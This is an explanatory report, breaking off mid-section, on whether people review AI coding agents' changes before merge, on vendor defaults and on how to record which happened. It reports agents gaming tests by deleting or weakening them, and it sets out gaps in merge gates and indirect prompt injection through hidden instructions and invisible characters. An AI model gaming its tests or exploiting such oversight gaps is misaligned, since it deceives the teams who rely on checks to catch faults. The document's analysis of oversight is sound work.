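# Human review and autonomous merging of AI coding agents' changes, and how to record which took place

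## How an AI agent's code change reaches production

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes changes to software by running tools. It opens and edits files, runs the project's tests, reads the results and tries again. Earlier coding assistants only suggested text, which a programmer accepted or ignored. An agent's changes usually go through the same steps as a programmer's before they join a project. Software teams adopted these steps long before agents existed, partly so that a second person could catch mistakes before they reached users. Some teams require a person to review every change an agent makes, while others let an agent approve changes or merge them into the main code without human review. When a change later causes trouble, engineers and auditors need to know which of these happened, but they cannot always tell from the records.

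### From task to deployment

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the documentation and contract terms of coding agents, counts nine events from the assignment of a task to deployment. An invented example can illustrate nearly all of them. An online shop loses orders whenever its payment provider is slow to answer, so a developer assigns a coding agent to make the shop's software retry payment requests that time out. The shop keeps its code on GitHub, a widely used hosting platform whose terminology the rest of the industry largely shares.

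The task starts an agent session, which is one continuous run of the agent with its instructions, actions and transcript. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of development where edits don't affect the main code. It finds the payment function, wraps the request in a loop that makes up to three attempts, and writes a test. It then saves the work as a commit. GitHub's *Commits* defines a commit as a record of changes to one or more files and explains that Git, the underlying version-control system, gives each commit a unique identifier called a hash. Saving any further edit creates a new commit with a new hash, so the hash identifies exactly which version of the code someone looked at.

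The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request brings together the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The latest commit in the pull request is its head revision, which changes if the agent pushes a correction.

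Automated checks run next, typically tests, trial builds and scans for known security problems. The shop's tests pass. They simulate a provider that never received the payment request, but not one that took the money and answered late. In the second case, the new loop charges the customer twice.

On GitHub, a reviewer reads the diff and then comments, approves or requests changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. An approval signals that the changes are ready to merge. The merge has to wait for an approval only if the merge gate, the set of rules that the platform enforces before a merge, requires one. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can require a certain number of approvals from people with write permission, an approval from the designated owner of the affected code, or a pass from particular checks.

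These rules are optional and have gaps. A required check counts as passed even if it was skipped. By default, the rules don't apply to administrators. An approval also remains valid after later commits unless the team has turned on a setting that dismisses stale approvals when the diff changes. A main branch that requires approval can therefore still contain code that nobody approved.

The merge adds the change to the main branch, and deployment then releases the new version to the shop's customers. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* treats deployment as a separate step with its own optional gate. A team can require approval from one of up to six listed people or groups, or set a timer that delays the deployment by up to 30 days. By default, administrators can bypass this gate too. Many teams add no gate here and deploy every merge automatically, so the merge is the last point at which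 a person could stop the change.

### Two places for a person

A person can take part while the agent is working or after it has finished, and people often use "human in the loop" to mean only one of these.

During the session, the agent can stop and ask before it acts. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, these prompts cover running commands and modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The person answering judges an action, for example whether a command might delete something or send data somewhere it should not go. Anthropic says that after enough prompts people stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. Its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic published the figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and it grants that most of them probably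 concern safe, routine commands, so the rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, offers as an untested hypothesis that developers look less closely as requests pile up within a session. The study also suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, which would let a person judge the plan before the agent acts on it.

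Before the merge, the person judges whether the code should join the project, and how the agent wrote it hardly matters. In the shop's case, no command the agent ran was dangerous. A developer who carefully approved each one would have protected the laptop and the network but could still have missed the double charge. A prompt to modify a file may show the edit, so an attentive developer could catch the fault there, but they would see the work only piece by piece, while it was still changing.

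Supervising an agent while it works and reviewing its finished change are independent. A developer may answer every prompt from the agent and then merge the pull request without reading the finished diff. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Nobody was approving commands overnight, but the pull requests were still only proposals, and a colleague could have reviewed them thoroughly before they were merged.

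An agent can start a pull request that someone else has the authority to merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) provides clear enough evidence of this, despite some limitations. It traced 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools. With three of the tools, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but across the whole collection, automated accounts merged only 14 of the pull requests that agents had started. Most of the data comes from mid-2025, which is old for this field. The method also counts any account without an automated type or a telltale name as human, so an agent using a developer's login would be counted as the developer.

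### Two modes, and an older scale

The rest of this report defines each mode by what must happen before the merge. In human-in-the-loop mode, a person must review and accept the agent's change before it joins the main code. In autonomous mode, the change can join without any person reviewing it. The developer who watched the agent all afternoon and merged its change without reading it was working in autonomous mode, because nothing required anyone to review the result. The overnight agent may have been working in human-in-the-loop mode.

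Engineers have drawn finer distinctions than this for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of people operating underwater vehicles and manipulator arms remotely, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything. At level five the computer acts if the person approves. At level six, in the widely cited version of the scale, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. Above that the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards. Chung and Hassan place tools that only suggest code at levels two and three, agents that execute after approval at level five, and agents that execute autonomously at level six and above.

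The scale fits merging fairly well. A gate that waits for a person's approval is level five. A merge that doesn't wait for approval is higher, and a deployment on a timer that people can cancel is close to level six. But the scale gives one number to an arrangement that needs several. The overnight agent ran its commands at level seven or above, while its changes may have been merged at level five. Later researchers found the same problem in other fields and split automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision.

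Farrag and Saber came to a similar view from the documentation of coding tools. They began with a single scale of oversight but found a product they could not place on it. Its agent approves pull requests itself when it rates their risk below a threshold the customer has set. This is a gate, since pull requests above the threshold do not get the agent's approval, but no person performs the check. So they asked two questions instead, whether a mechanism holds up the work until a check occurs, and whether a person performs that check.

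| | A person checks | Software or an agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| **The work waits for the check** | A required approval from a colleague | Required tests; an agent that approves below a risk threshold |
| **The work can go ahead regardless** | Advice to review before merging | A review bot whose comments nobody has to answer |

A second person classified the mechanisms without seeing the first set of answers and mostly agreed, but the comparison covered only 13 items for one question and 12 for the other. The grid also describes what vendors document, and teams may use the same products quite differently. Still, it separates arrangements that the two mode labels group together. For example, required tests and an ignored review bot both count as autonomous mode if nothing else guards the merge, but only the tests can stop a bad change.

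### Who executes, who decides, and what took place

The executor of an approval or merge is the account, agent or script that carried it out. The decider is the person or agent whose judgement it rested on. A colleague who reads the shop's diff and presses the merge button is both the executor and the decider.

Ordinary platform features can separate the decider of a merge from its executor. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that someone with write permission can enable auto-merge for a pull request, and GitHub then merges it once every required review and check has passed. GitHub is then the executor, and the decider is whoever gave the approval, perhaps hours earlier. Farrag and Saber point out that auto-merge turns off if someone without write permission pushes new changes, but stays on if the push comes from an account with write permission, including an agent's.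 Unless the team dismisses stale approvals, GitHub can use the colleague's earlier approval to merge a head revision she never saw into the main branch.

Conversely, an agent can make the decision while the record shows a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines this pattern at a financial technology startup.

The mode a team configured in its settings can also differ from the oversight a particular change received. An administrator may bypass a rule that requires human approval, or a colleague may read a diff that no rule required anyone to review. The level of oversight is what a person did about the change before it took effect, from a full review to nothing.

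### The same change in four set-ups

The shop's payment fix can reach the main branch in at least four ways, all starting from the same code and the same passing tests.

| Set-up | Configured mode | Approval on record | Decider | What a person did about this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague reads and approves | Human-in-the-loop | From a person | The colleague | Reviewed it |
| A colleague clicks without reading | Human-in-the-loop | From a person | In name, the colleague | Clicked a button |
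| An agent approves under a policy | Autonomous | From an agent | The approving agent | Nothing |
| Nobody approves | Autonomous | None | The coding agent, or a fixed merge rule | Nothing |

The colleague who reads the diff has a fair chance of asking what happens if the provider takes the money but responds late. If she does, she requests changes, the agent adds a reference number that lets the provider recognise a repeated request, and she approves the new head revision. She might also miss the problem, even if she reads carefully.

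A colleague who clicks "approve" without reading the code meets the same review requirement as one who reads it carefully. Farrag and Saber make this point about a related control, the approval GitHub asks for before automated checks run on an agent's code, which requires a user to click but not to read anything. The usual records don't help afterwards, because a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review are indistinguishable in the event histories that Chung and Hassan worked from. If the colleague didn't read the code, it is hard to say who decided to merge it. The only judgement anyone formed about the code may have been the coding agent's own, that the work was finished.

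When an agent approves changes under a policy, the outcome depends on how the team wrote the policy and how the agent reads the change. A dozen lines with passing tests may count as low risk, but a policy that requires human review of everything touching payments would have sent this one to a human reviewer. When the agent approves a change, it makes that decision under a policy that a person set earlier for a whole class of changes. By contrast, the simpler bots that have merged routine library updates for years apply a fixed rule, such as accepting any minor release whose tests pass, without assessing what the new code does.

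When a change can merge without anyone's approval, only the tests can stop it. In this case the tests don't check for the double charge, so the bug goes live with the next deployment.

The mode label groups the colleague who read the diff with the one who only clicked approve. A search for changes without an approval finds only the last set-up and misses the one in which an agent gave the approval. Sorting by what a person did about the particular change separates the careful review from the other three set-ups, in which a person did little or nothing.

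## What today's coding agents may do without a person's approval

By default, the main coding agents all require approval for some actions, from either a person or an automated check. They differ in which actions need approval, and most let the customer change this. Farrag and Saber's study is the fullest comparison. Its two questions, whether the work waits for a check and whether a person performs that check, also apply to products that have appeared or changed since they collected their documents on 16 August 2026.

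### Fifteen gates, thirteen of them optional

Farrag and Saber studied four tools: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, the agents in the code editor Cursor, and Cognition's Devin. They did not study Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their archive of 121 documents contains the tools' documentation, GitHub's pages on its merge and deployment controls, and 18 policy documents on who is responsible for the tools' output.

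The second person who classified the mechanisms agreed with Farrag's answers on 23 of 25 decisions. Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot's cloud agent may not merge its own pull request. The second person couldn't find this rule in the archive because the web address listed for its page had returned an error.

Fifteen of the 18 mechanisms make the work wait for a check, and a person performs the check in 12 of those 15. But 13 of the 15 are optional, since the vendors' pages describe how to turn them on, turn them off or bypass them. The exceptions are the rule about Copilot's cloud agent and a prompt that Devin shows before certain deployments.

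The figure of 15 overstates how strict the tools are. Six of the 15 are general GitHub settings, such as required approvals, which apply to anyone's code and are, by the paper's inference, off by default. Another four apply only in a mode that the user can leave, and a stricter count would exclude them, leaving 11. Vendors explicitly state the default for only six of the 15.

Claims that a tool has *no* gate are even less reliable. Later readers overturned five of the study's eight such claims. For example, the first reading missed a page containing Claude Code's rule about merging.

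### Gates that wait for a person

Copilot's cloud agent takes an assigned task, works in a temporary environment and opens a draft pull request. GitHub doesn't let it approve or merge any pull request, or mark its own pull requests as ready for review. The person who assigned the task can't approve the result either, so any required approval has to come from someone else. Farrag and Saber found no setting that turns off the rule against merging.

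The rule guarantees that a person merges the change, but not that anyone reads it. According to GitHub's instructions for reviewing the agent's work, another reviewer must approve the change before the merge, but Farrag and Saber point out that this applies only where the repository requires approvals.

By default, the automated checks on the cloud agent's code also need a person's approval to run, because the checks can have access to passwords and other secrets. A repository administrator can remove this requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from the agent may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

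These limits don't apply to the rest of the Copilot range. Copilot's desktop app has an agent merge feature, which Farrag and Saber found on a GitHub page outside their archive. When a user turns it on for a pull request, a Copilot session reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. An auditor who has heard only that "Copilot can't merge" would misread such a merge.

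Codex applies its approval controls to the session instead. By default it works inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the project's files. There it edits files and runs routine commands without asking, but it asks the user before changing files elsewhere or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Pushing a change to a shared repository needs the network, so under the default settings Codex first prompts the developer, but only for permission to run the command.

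Devin needs the user's explicit approval for every deployment through its own hosting feature, and Farrag and Saber found no way to turn off the prompt. Enterprise organisations don't get the hosting feature, so this requirement doesn't apply to them.

### Approvals that an agent gives

Cursor sells an agent that approves pull requests below a risk limit, the product that Farrag and Saber could not place on a single scale. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, a team turns on automatic approval and describes what it considers safe. If the team also uses Cursor's other review agents, the approval agent withholds approval at any risk rating when those agents report something that needs a human, or when their checks are still running after about eight minutes.

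Teams can add policy files to their code directories. The file nearest to the changed code takes priority and overrides the general risk limit. The online shop could put one in its payments directory that requires a human reviewer, and the agent should then leave the retry fix to a person, however low it rated the risk. A pull request can't loosen its own rules by editing a policy file, because the agent applies the version from the branch it would merge into, or asks for human review if it can't determine that version.

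A missing approval, whether from the agent or a person, blocks a merge only if the repository requires approvals. By default, the agent's status check passes even when it finishes a run without approving, so a passing check doesn't show that the agent approved the change. A team can turn on a setting that makes the check fail in that case.

On Cursor's Team plans, every member can edit the agent's settings, while on Enterprise plans only administrators can. A developer on a Team plan could therefore raise the risk limit that determines whether an agent may approve that developer's own changes. Cursor's template for a similar agent, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, is more cautious and includes an instruction not to approve changes that the code's owner must review. Farrag and Saber found that agents with approval rights in Cursor can also dismiss earlier reviews, so an agent can override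 a person's review.

On 1 September 2026, sixteen days after the study's collection date, GitHub added a comparable power to Copilot code review, a separate product from the cloud agent. Copilot code review had previously only commented on pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), it can now give an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires. The feature is in preview and off by default.

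Administrators at three levels control whether Copilot can approve changes. Enterprise administrators can keep this off everywhere or let each organisation decide. Organisation administrators can turn it on for all or some repositories, turn it off, or leave the choice to each repository. Repository administrators can also limit the file paths where Copilot may approve changes, so the shop could let it approve changes to documentation but not to payment code.

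Even when this power is off, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements, but someone reading the pull request a year later could easily mistake it for an approval. GitHub also says that new commits cancel Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". But new commits cancel a human's approval only if the team has turned on the setting for stale approvals, so it is unclear whether they always cancel Copilot's.

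Copilot code review can also fully review pull requests that the cloud agent opened, as GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in late August. One company's products can therefore both write a change and review it. GitHub's September announcement mentions no exception for these pull requests. If Copilot's approval counts there too, a repository that requires one approval could satisfy its rule before any person had read the code. A person would still have to merge the change, but could do so without opening the diff.

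### When a second model answers the prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, a second model decides instead of the user whether to allow the agent's actions. Neither is equivalent to a colleague's review of the finished change.

By default, though, auto mode stops Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, disabling automated checks or deploying to production, according to Anthropic. The user can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, which lets Claude try it again. Farrag and Saber therefore count the merge rule as a check by a person, although a model decides when to apply it. That seems fair for a merge the user has expressly allowed.

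Auto mode also permits pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the main one. A push adds commits to a branch directly, with no pull request to approve. Branch protection still applies, so the shop's retry fix needs a pull request only if the repository's protection rules require one. A team that wants a person to decide each time can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it pushes.

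As of late November 2026, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in Manual mode instead, where Claude asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Scripted runs, in which nobody may be present to answer, also start in Manual mode. In those runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the team has allowed it in advance or set up another way to approve it. Administrators can set a different starting mode or turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

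OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes auto-review as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. By default, Codex sends its approval requests to the user. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which also runs Codex, users must enable auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu, where they must still select it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report that sessions in auto-review stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

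### When only the repository's rules remain

In some modes, the tool itself blocks almost nothing. Full access in Codex removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's equivalent, `bypassPermissions`, skips nearly all prompts but still obeys rules that forbid particular actions. Copilot's command-line tool normally asks before it changes files or runs commands, and GitHub's *Application card* calls these prompts "a key safety mechanism". Farrag and Saber found that the card also describes an autopilot mode, in which the user grants full permissions in advance.

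Devin also belongs in this group when it comes to merging. Cognition recommends human review, but Devin's interface offers merging and automatic merging as ordinary actions, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in Devin that requires a review before either one.

In all these cases the repository's rules can still stop the change. If the shop's main branch requires a colleague's approval, an agent with full access to a developer's laptop still needs that approval, unless it is using the login of an administrator who is exempt from the rules. If the branch doesn't require approval, the agent can add the change to it without review.

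| Product | What it holds back | Default | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Approving or merging any pull request | Always held back | Nobody, as far as the documentation shows |
| Copilot code review | Giving an approval that counts | Held back | Enterprise, organisation and repository administrators |
| Claude Code, interactive | Merging a pull request that no human approved; deploying to production | Auto mode | The user, for one action or by switching modes; administrators |
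| Claude Code, scripted | Any action that needs approval | Manual mode, which denies it | Whoever configures the run |
| Cursor's approval agent | Approving above the team's risk limit | Off until a team sets it up | Any member on Team plans; administrators on Enterprise plans |
| Devin | Deploying through its own hosting; nothing at the merge | Prompt on | Nobody, as far as the documentation shows |
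| Codex | Changing files outside the project; using the network | Asks the user | The user, within limits that administrators set |

The entries for Devin and Copilot's cloud agent reflect the documentation of August 2026. Those for Claude Code and Cursor date from late November.

### Why a tool's name doesn't settle the mode

An auditor who learns that Claude Code wrote a change in 2026 also needs the date of the change, because the tool's default approval setting changed during the year. When Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March, as a preview for one plan, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for individual subscribers and small teams on 14 August but remained optional for Enterprise customers. By late November it was the default for Enterprise customers too.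 Farrag and Saber's table correctly recorded the August position but was out of date on this point within about three months.

On 20 August OpenAI retired Codex's `untrusted` approval policy, which had prompted the user before any command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Sessions configured with the old policy now fail immediately, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a practitioner's guide to the change (Vaughan, 2026). The direct replacement doesn't prompt the user before edits inside the sandbox, so a team that switches to it loses a checkpoint unless it writes extra rules, such as one requiring a prompt before each push.

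The names of settings can also mislead. OpenAI's documentation said that Codex, when run with the `--full-auto` option, asks before leaving the sandbox. Vaughan says that it never asks. OpenAI has since moved to remove the option, but it may still appear in old scripts and logs, where a reader can't tell from the name which behaviour applied.

Many users change the default. In June 2026, when Claude Code still asked for permission by default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic published these figures as part of the same argument for fewer prompts, but they still show that the documented default was a poor guide to the permissions many users had chosen.

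The mode can change partway through a session. In Claude Code, a developer can switch modes with a keystroke, and some permission prompts include an option that both approves the command and turns on auto mode. A person may therefore have approved each edit in the first half of the shop's retry fix and seen none of the second half.

An auditor therefore needs the product's version and its settings during the session to determine which mode produced a particular merge. The repository's rules on the day of the merge matter more, because with most of these tools only those rules determine whether a person had to review the change.

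## The case for a person reviewing every change before merge

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, tells teams in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to require a developer's explicit approval before they merge any AI-generated code, and not to accept an AI's approval as a substitute. The approval should mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the change.

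Working developers give similar reasons for human review, and they also raise most of the objections to it. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. They used a language model to label the claims, then worked out, largely by hand, which factors practitioners believe affect which others. The resulting theory rests on opinions, not measured effects. The researchers warn that language models may have written some of the posts, and that such articles and threads over-represent vocal early adopters and companies promoting their products.

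Four arguments support reviewing every change, and they don't all call for the same reviewer.

### Errors the author cannot see

A change needs a reviewer other than its author. The author checks it against their own understanding of the task, so if that understanding is wrong, they will usually miss the error, and so will any tests they wrote. Someone who understands the task differently has a better chance of noticing it.

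In the shop's retry fix, for example, the agent assumed a timeout meant that the provider had received nothing, and it wrote both the code and the test on that assumption. OWASP holds that tests give no independent assurance when the same agent wrote the code. It also warns that agents get tests to pass by deleting failing tests, weakening their checks, or writing new ones that treat the faulty behaviour as correct.

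So far this supports a second reviewer, which could be another model. The argument for a *person* also assumes that people know relevant things that models don't. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, an entry on the software engineer Addy Osmani's website, claims that people have judgement and domain knowledge that models lack. For example, the shop's colleague might remember customers complaining about double charges after an earlier outage, even though nobody wrote the complaints down.

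Practitioners disagree about how much automated reviewers miss. According to one source in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, an AI reviewer caught about 82% of planted bugs. According to another, such tools catch style issues but miss faults that appear only under heavy load. The premise also weakens as models improve and as teams write down more of what they know.

### Knowledge for the next repair

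When the shop's payments go wrong, an engineer has to work out what the retry loop does before changing it. Someone who has read and understood the code can do this sooner. A colleague who wrote the code would have understood it even if the reviewer only skimmed it, but if an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the only person who reads it before it goes live. Without review, the team may end up maintaining code that none of its members has understood.

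Agarwal and colleagues call this gap comprehension debt. One practitioner in their sample wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." Others expect the problem to get worse over time. Developers learn to review by writing code themselves and getting careful comments on it, so a team that does less of both gradually gets worse at reviewing.

Reviewers gain this benefit only if they read the code closely. A reviewer who checks only that a change meets its goal can catch a fault without learning how the code works. As one practitioner put it, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." The argument also assumes that people will make, or at least direct, later repairs. If an agent can diagnose and fix a fault, the team needs to know less about the code, though someone still has to judge whether the diagnosis is right.

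### Someone who can answer for the change

After a failure, people want to know why the team accepted the change, and only someone who considered it at the time can explain. A coding agent is poorly placed to do this, because its session has ended and a new session has no memory of it unless someone kept the transcript. A named person can explain the decision later and be held responsible for it, so on this argument every change needs a person who accepted it.

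OWASP wants every AI-generated change to have a human owner, and it rejects "the AI wrote it" as an excuse. It also wants teams to record which developer approved each change, along with the tool and model version. Some practitioners think people tend to read code more carefully when they know they will have to answer for it.

But the reviewer can explain only part of the history. The shop's colleague could say why she thought three payment attempts were safe, but she might not know why the agent chose three.

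This argument doesn't require a second person either. The developer who assigned the task could read and accept the result, and under OWASP's guidance, whichever developer accepts the code is responsible for it.

### An author under someone else's control

Separation of duties requires someone other than the author to approve a change. Any author might be dishonest, or might be following an attacker's instructions without knowing it, and such an author can't be relied on to stop a harmful change. Someone outside the attacker's control therefore has to approve each change before it is merged.

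Agents are exposed to this risk because they can mistake text they read for instructions. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. OWASP gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug whose report contains hidden instructions. Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages, error messages and the documentation of other people's software. The developer may see nothing odd in the bug report but could still notice that the diff removes a security check.

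This argument favours a person over a second agent as reviewer, because the second agent may read the same hostile text and obey it too. OWASP warns that injected instructions can spread from one agent to the next. A person is unlikely to follow an instruction hidden in a code comment, but an attacker can still deceive them, for example with invisible characters that change the order in which text appears on screen. The reviewer may then see something different from what the computer runs. OWASP recommends automated scans for these characters.

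Open-source projects have long let strangers propose changes while allowing only trusted maintainers to merge them. According to *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats its Copilot agent like an outside contributor to such a project, even though holding back the agent's automated checks slows testing.

GitHub says it doesn't let people approve changes they asked an agent to make because this restriction "maintains the expected controls" on required approvals. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests. Without the restriction, a developer could get around that rule by asking the agent to write a change and then approving it, so one person could get any change into a branch that is supposed to require two people.

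An honest developer who requested a change can be an adequate reviewer of it even if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the attacker doesn't control the developer. A dishonest developer's changes need a different reviewer. GitHub's reason supports review by a second party, but not necessarily by a person, and customers can now let Copilot's own approval count.

### More changes than people can read

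The most common objection in Agarwal and colleagues' sample is that agents produce code faster than people can review it. A team's capacity to review grows with the number of reviewers, while each developer's output can multiply. Practitioners say overloaded reviewers first skim and then lose the motivation to review well. Spending more of the day on review doesn't fully solve this, because many developers find reading an agent's code more tiring than writing their own.

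Defenders of universal review can reply that the team should limit what its agents submit. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and each of five developers can spend two hours a day on it. The team can then review 30 changes a day. If its agents open 60 a day, either half wait or people start approving changes they haven't read. A cap on open pull requests keeps the number to what the team can review, but the team gives up some of the speed it wanted from agents.

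Smaller changes also help reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the size and spread of a change affect how hard it is to review and how many defects reviewers find. OWASP suggests restricting an agent to certain directories where the tool allows this, and flagging any file the agent changes outside the task.

Review also delays merging. A post on apenwarr.ca proposes that every layer of approval makes a process ten times slower, so a 30-minute bug fix takes five hours once a colleague has to review it. The author admits having no theory behind the figure. Nearly all the extra time is spent waiting, so a team could partly reduce the delay by setting aside fixed times for review. Even so, if an agent writes the fix in five minutes, waiting for a person will take up almost all the time before the merge.

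Some code isn't worth the time a review takes. *Agentic Code Review*, also on Osmani's website, ties the need for review to how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people have to understand it. A weekend script that only its author will run scores low on all three, so most of the arguments for reviewing it are weak. A defender of review can accept this and still insist on it for software that customers depend on. The dispute is then about routine changes to that software, such as a spelling correction in the shop's help pages.

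### Approval without scrutiny

Reviewers may also trust the agent too readily. Agents tend to write tidy, conventional code, and practitioners report that this makes them less wary. One described senior engineers "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". OWASP describes a related problem, in which reviewers read the agent's summary, look for the change it mentions, and overlook edits to unrelated files. It calls this the most common review failure with coding agents but gives no figure.

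One reply is to ask the reviewer to check something specific against a source outside the diff. For the retry fix, the colleague could read the payment provider's documentation on repeated requests and write down what it says about charging twice. She would probably find that each request needs a reference number and see that the agent's code doesn't send one. Others could also verify her note, unlike a comment that only says "looks good to me".

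The reviewer also needs to know what the change was for. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners complain about having to reconstruct the purpose of an agent's code before they can judge it. The developer's original task description helps, because the agent's own summary will repeat any misunderstanding of the task.

Instructing reviewers to write a note can't force them to read the change, and a hurried reviewer can ask an agent to write the note. The platform enforces only part of what supporters of universal review want. A required approval guarantees a pause before the merge and an account name attached to it. Whether the reviewer reads the change properly depends on how much time they have and whether anyone objects when they don't. Approving a change without reviewing it can also do harm if colleagues take less care because they believe someone else has checked it.

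### When each change looks reasonable

A harder case for this view comes from 37signals, the company behind the project-management tool Basecamp. In early 2026, during the final sprint on Basecamp 5, it let its designers build features with agents. Its co-founder David Heinemeier Hansson later said in an interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, that many of the pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually, but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers had to repair it by hand.

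Pipeline Mag's *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, presents this as a failure of review, but Hansson's own accounts suggest that some changes had little or no review. In 37signals' *Pencils down*, a podcast episode recorded before the launch, he said the team had tried merging everything and fixing it afterwards, and that senior programmers struggled to keep up. In July, in 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, he said the company had put agents' output straight into the code base a couple of times and ended up with code that needed cleaning up.

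The company responded by adding human review. Someone more senior was to look over any Ruby or JavaScript changes that designers and junior programmers made, and could throw them all away and rebuild the feature. Hansson's explanation also supports involving a person. He said that an agent will write 700 lines where 35 would do, while a human programmer might propose getting most of the result with far less complexity.

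Even so, reviewing each pull request carefully might not have prevented the damage. Suppose one agent makes the shop's payment function try each request three times, and a week later another makes the network code underneath it do the same. Each change looks sensible by itself, but together they can send a failing request nine times. A reviewer would catch this only if they knew about the earlier change or looked beyond the diff. Splitting work into smaller pull requests helps reviewers handle the volume but makes this kind of fault harder to see.

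Pipeline Mag quotes a critic, Jared Smith, who says the real failure was that "nobody owned the aggregate". Hansson, by contrast, now thinks the company was wrong to return to manual review by programmers, according to FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), a Japanese summary of his September keynote. He believes the original plan would probably have worked with Anthropic's later Fable model, though nobody has repeated the project with that model to find out. Still, he has acted on his confidence in agents, announcing that 37signals has stopped writing code by hand (Tagwerker, 2026, *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails*).

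Hansson still reviews some of what agents write. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that for the latest version of Omarchy, his Linux-based operating system, he had reviewed the overall shape of all the code and the individual lines of its critical parts, but had not looked at much of the interface code. This falls short of OWASP's rule, but he did review the system as a whole, which approving one pull request at a time does not accomplish. A team that requires a person to approve every change still has to give someone the time and authority to examine how the changes fit together.

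## The case for merging some or all changes without a person's review

A reviewer who spends an hour approving spelling corrections has an hour less for payment code. Critics of universal review start from this limit on reviewers' time. Some want to scale review to risk, with people reviewing the changes that could do serious or lasting harm and automated checks clearing the rest. Others hold that machines now verify code well enough to replace human inspection as the normal check. Scaling review to risk requires a reliable way to tell payment code from a help page, but not a machine that reviews payment code as well as a person does.

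### How a risk rule sorts changes

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a rule of this kind. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, argues that it is better to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than to ask whether a human read the code. Addy Osmani, who defends human judgement in review on his own website, is a co-author. The team runs tests, a general AI review and a separate security review, and a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, names the files for billing, the auto-updater and the configuration of automated checks.

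A rule can draw on which files a change touches, how large it is, how easily the team could undo its effects, and what the automated reviewers found. According to VirtusLab, a software vendor, the online whiteboard company Miro rates each change once by fixed rules about file paths and once by an AI review, then uses the higher rating. The AI can therefore raise the rating set by the fixed rules but never lower it. If Miro averaged the two ratings, an AI review that found no problems could bring a payment change below the threshold for human review.

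Meta trained a model on earlier changes and the incidents that followed them to estimate how likely a new change is to cause an incident, according to Zartis' *Your AI Pipeline Is Fast. Your Review Gate Isn't*. Its RADAR system combines this score with fixed rules, an AI review and other automated checks to decide whether a change can merge without a person. Vaughan's *RADAR at Meta* (2026) lists changes that never qualify, including code that falls under US financial-reporting law, sensitive infrastructure and anything a reviewer has already rejected. By November 2026 PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had a similar open-source system that lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Cursor's risk limit and Copilot's path limits let other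 teams buy something similar.

### Three small changes

The online shop might rate three changes as follows.

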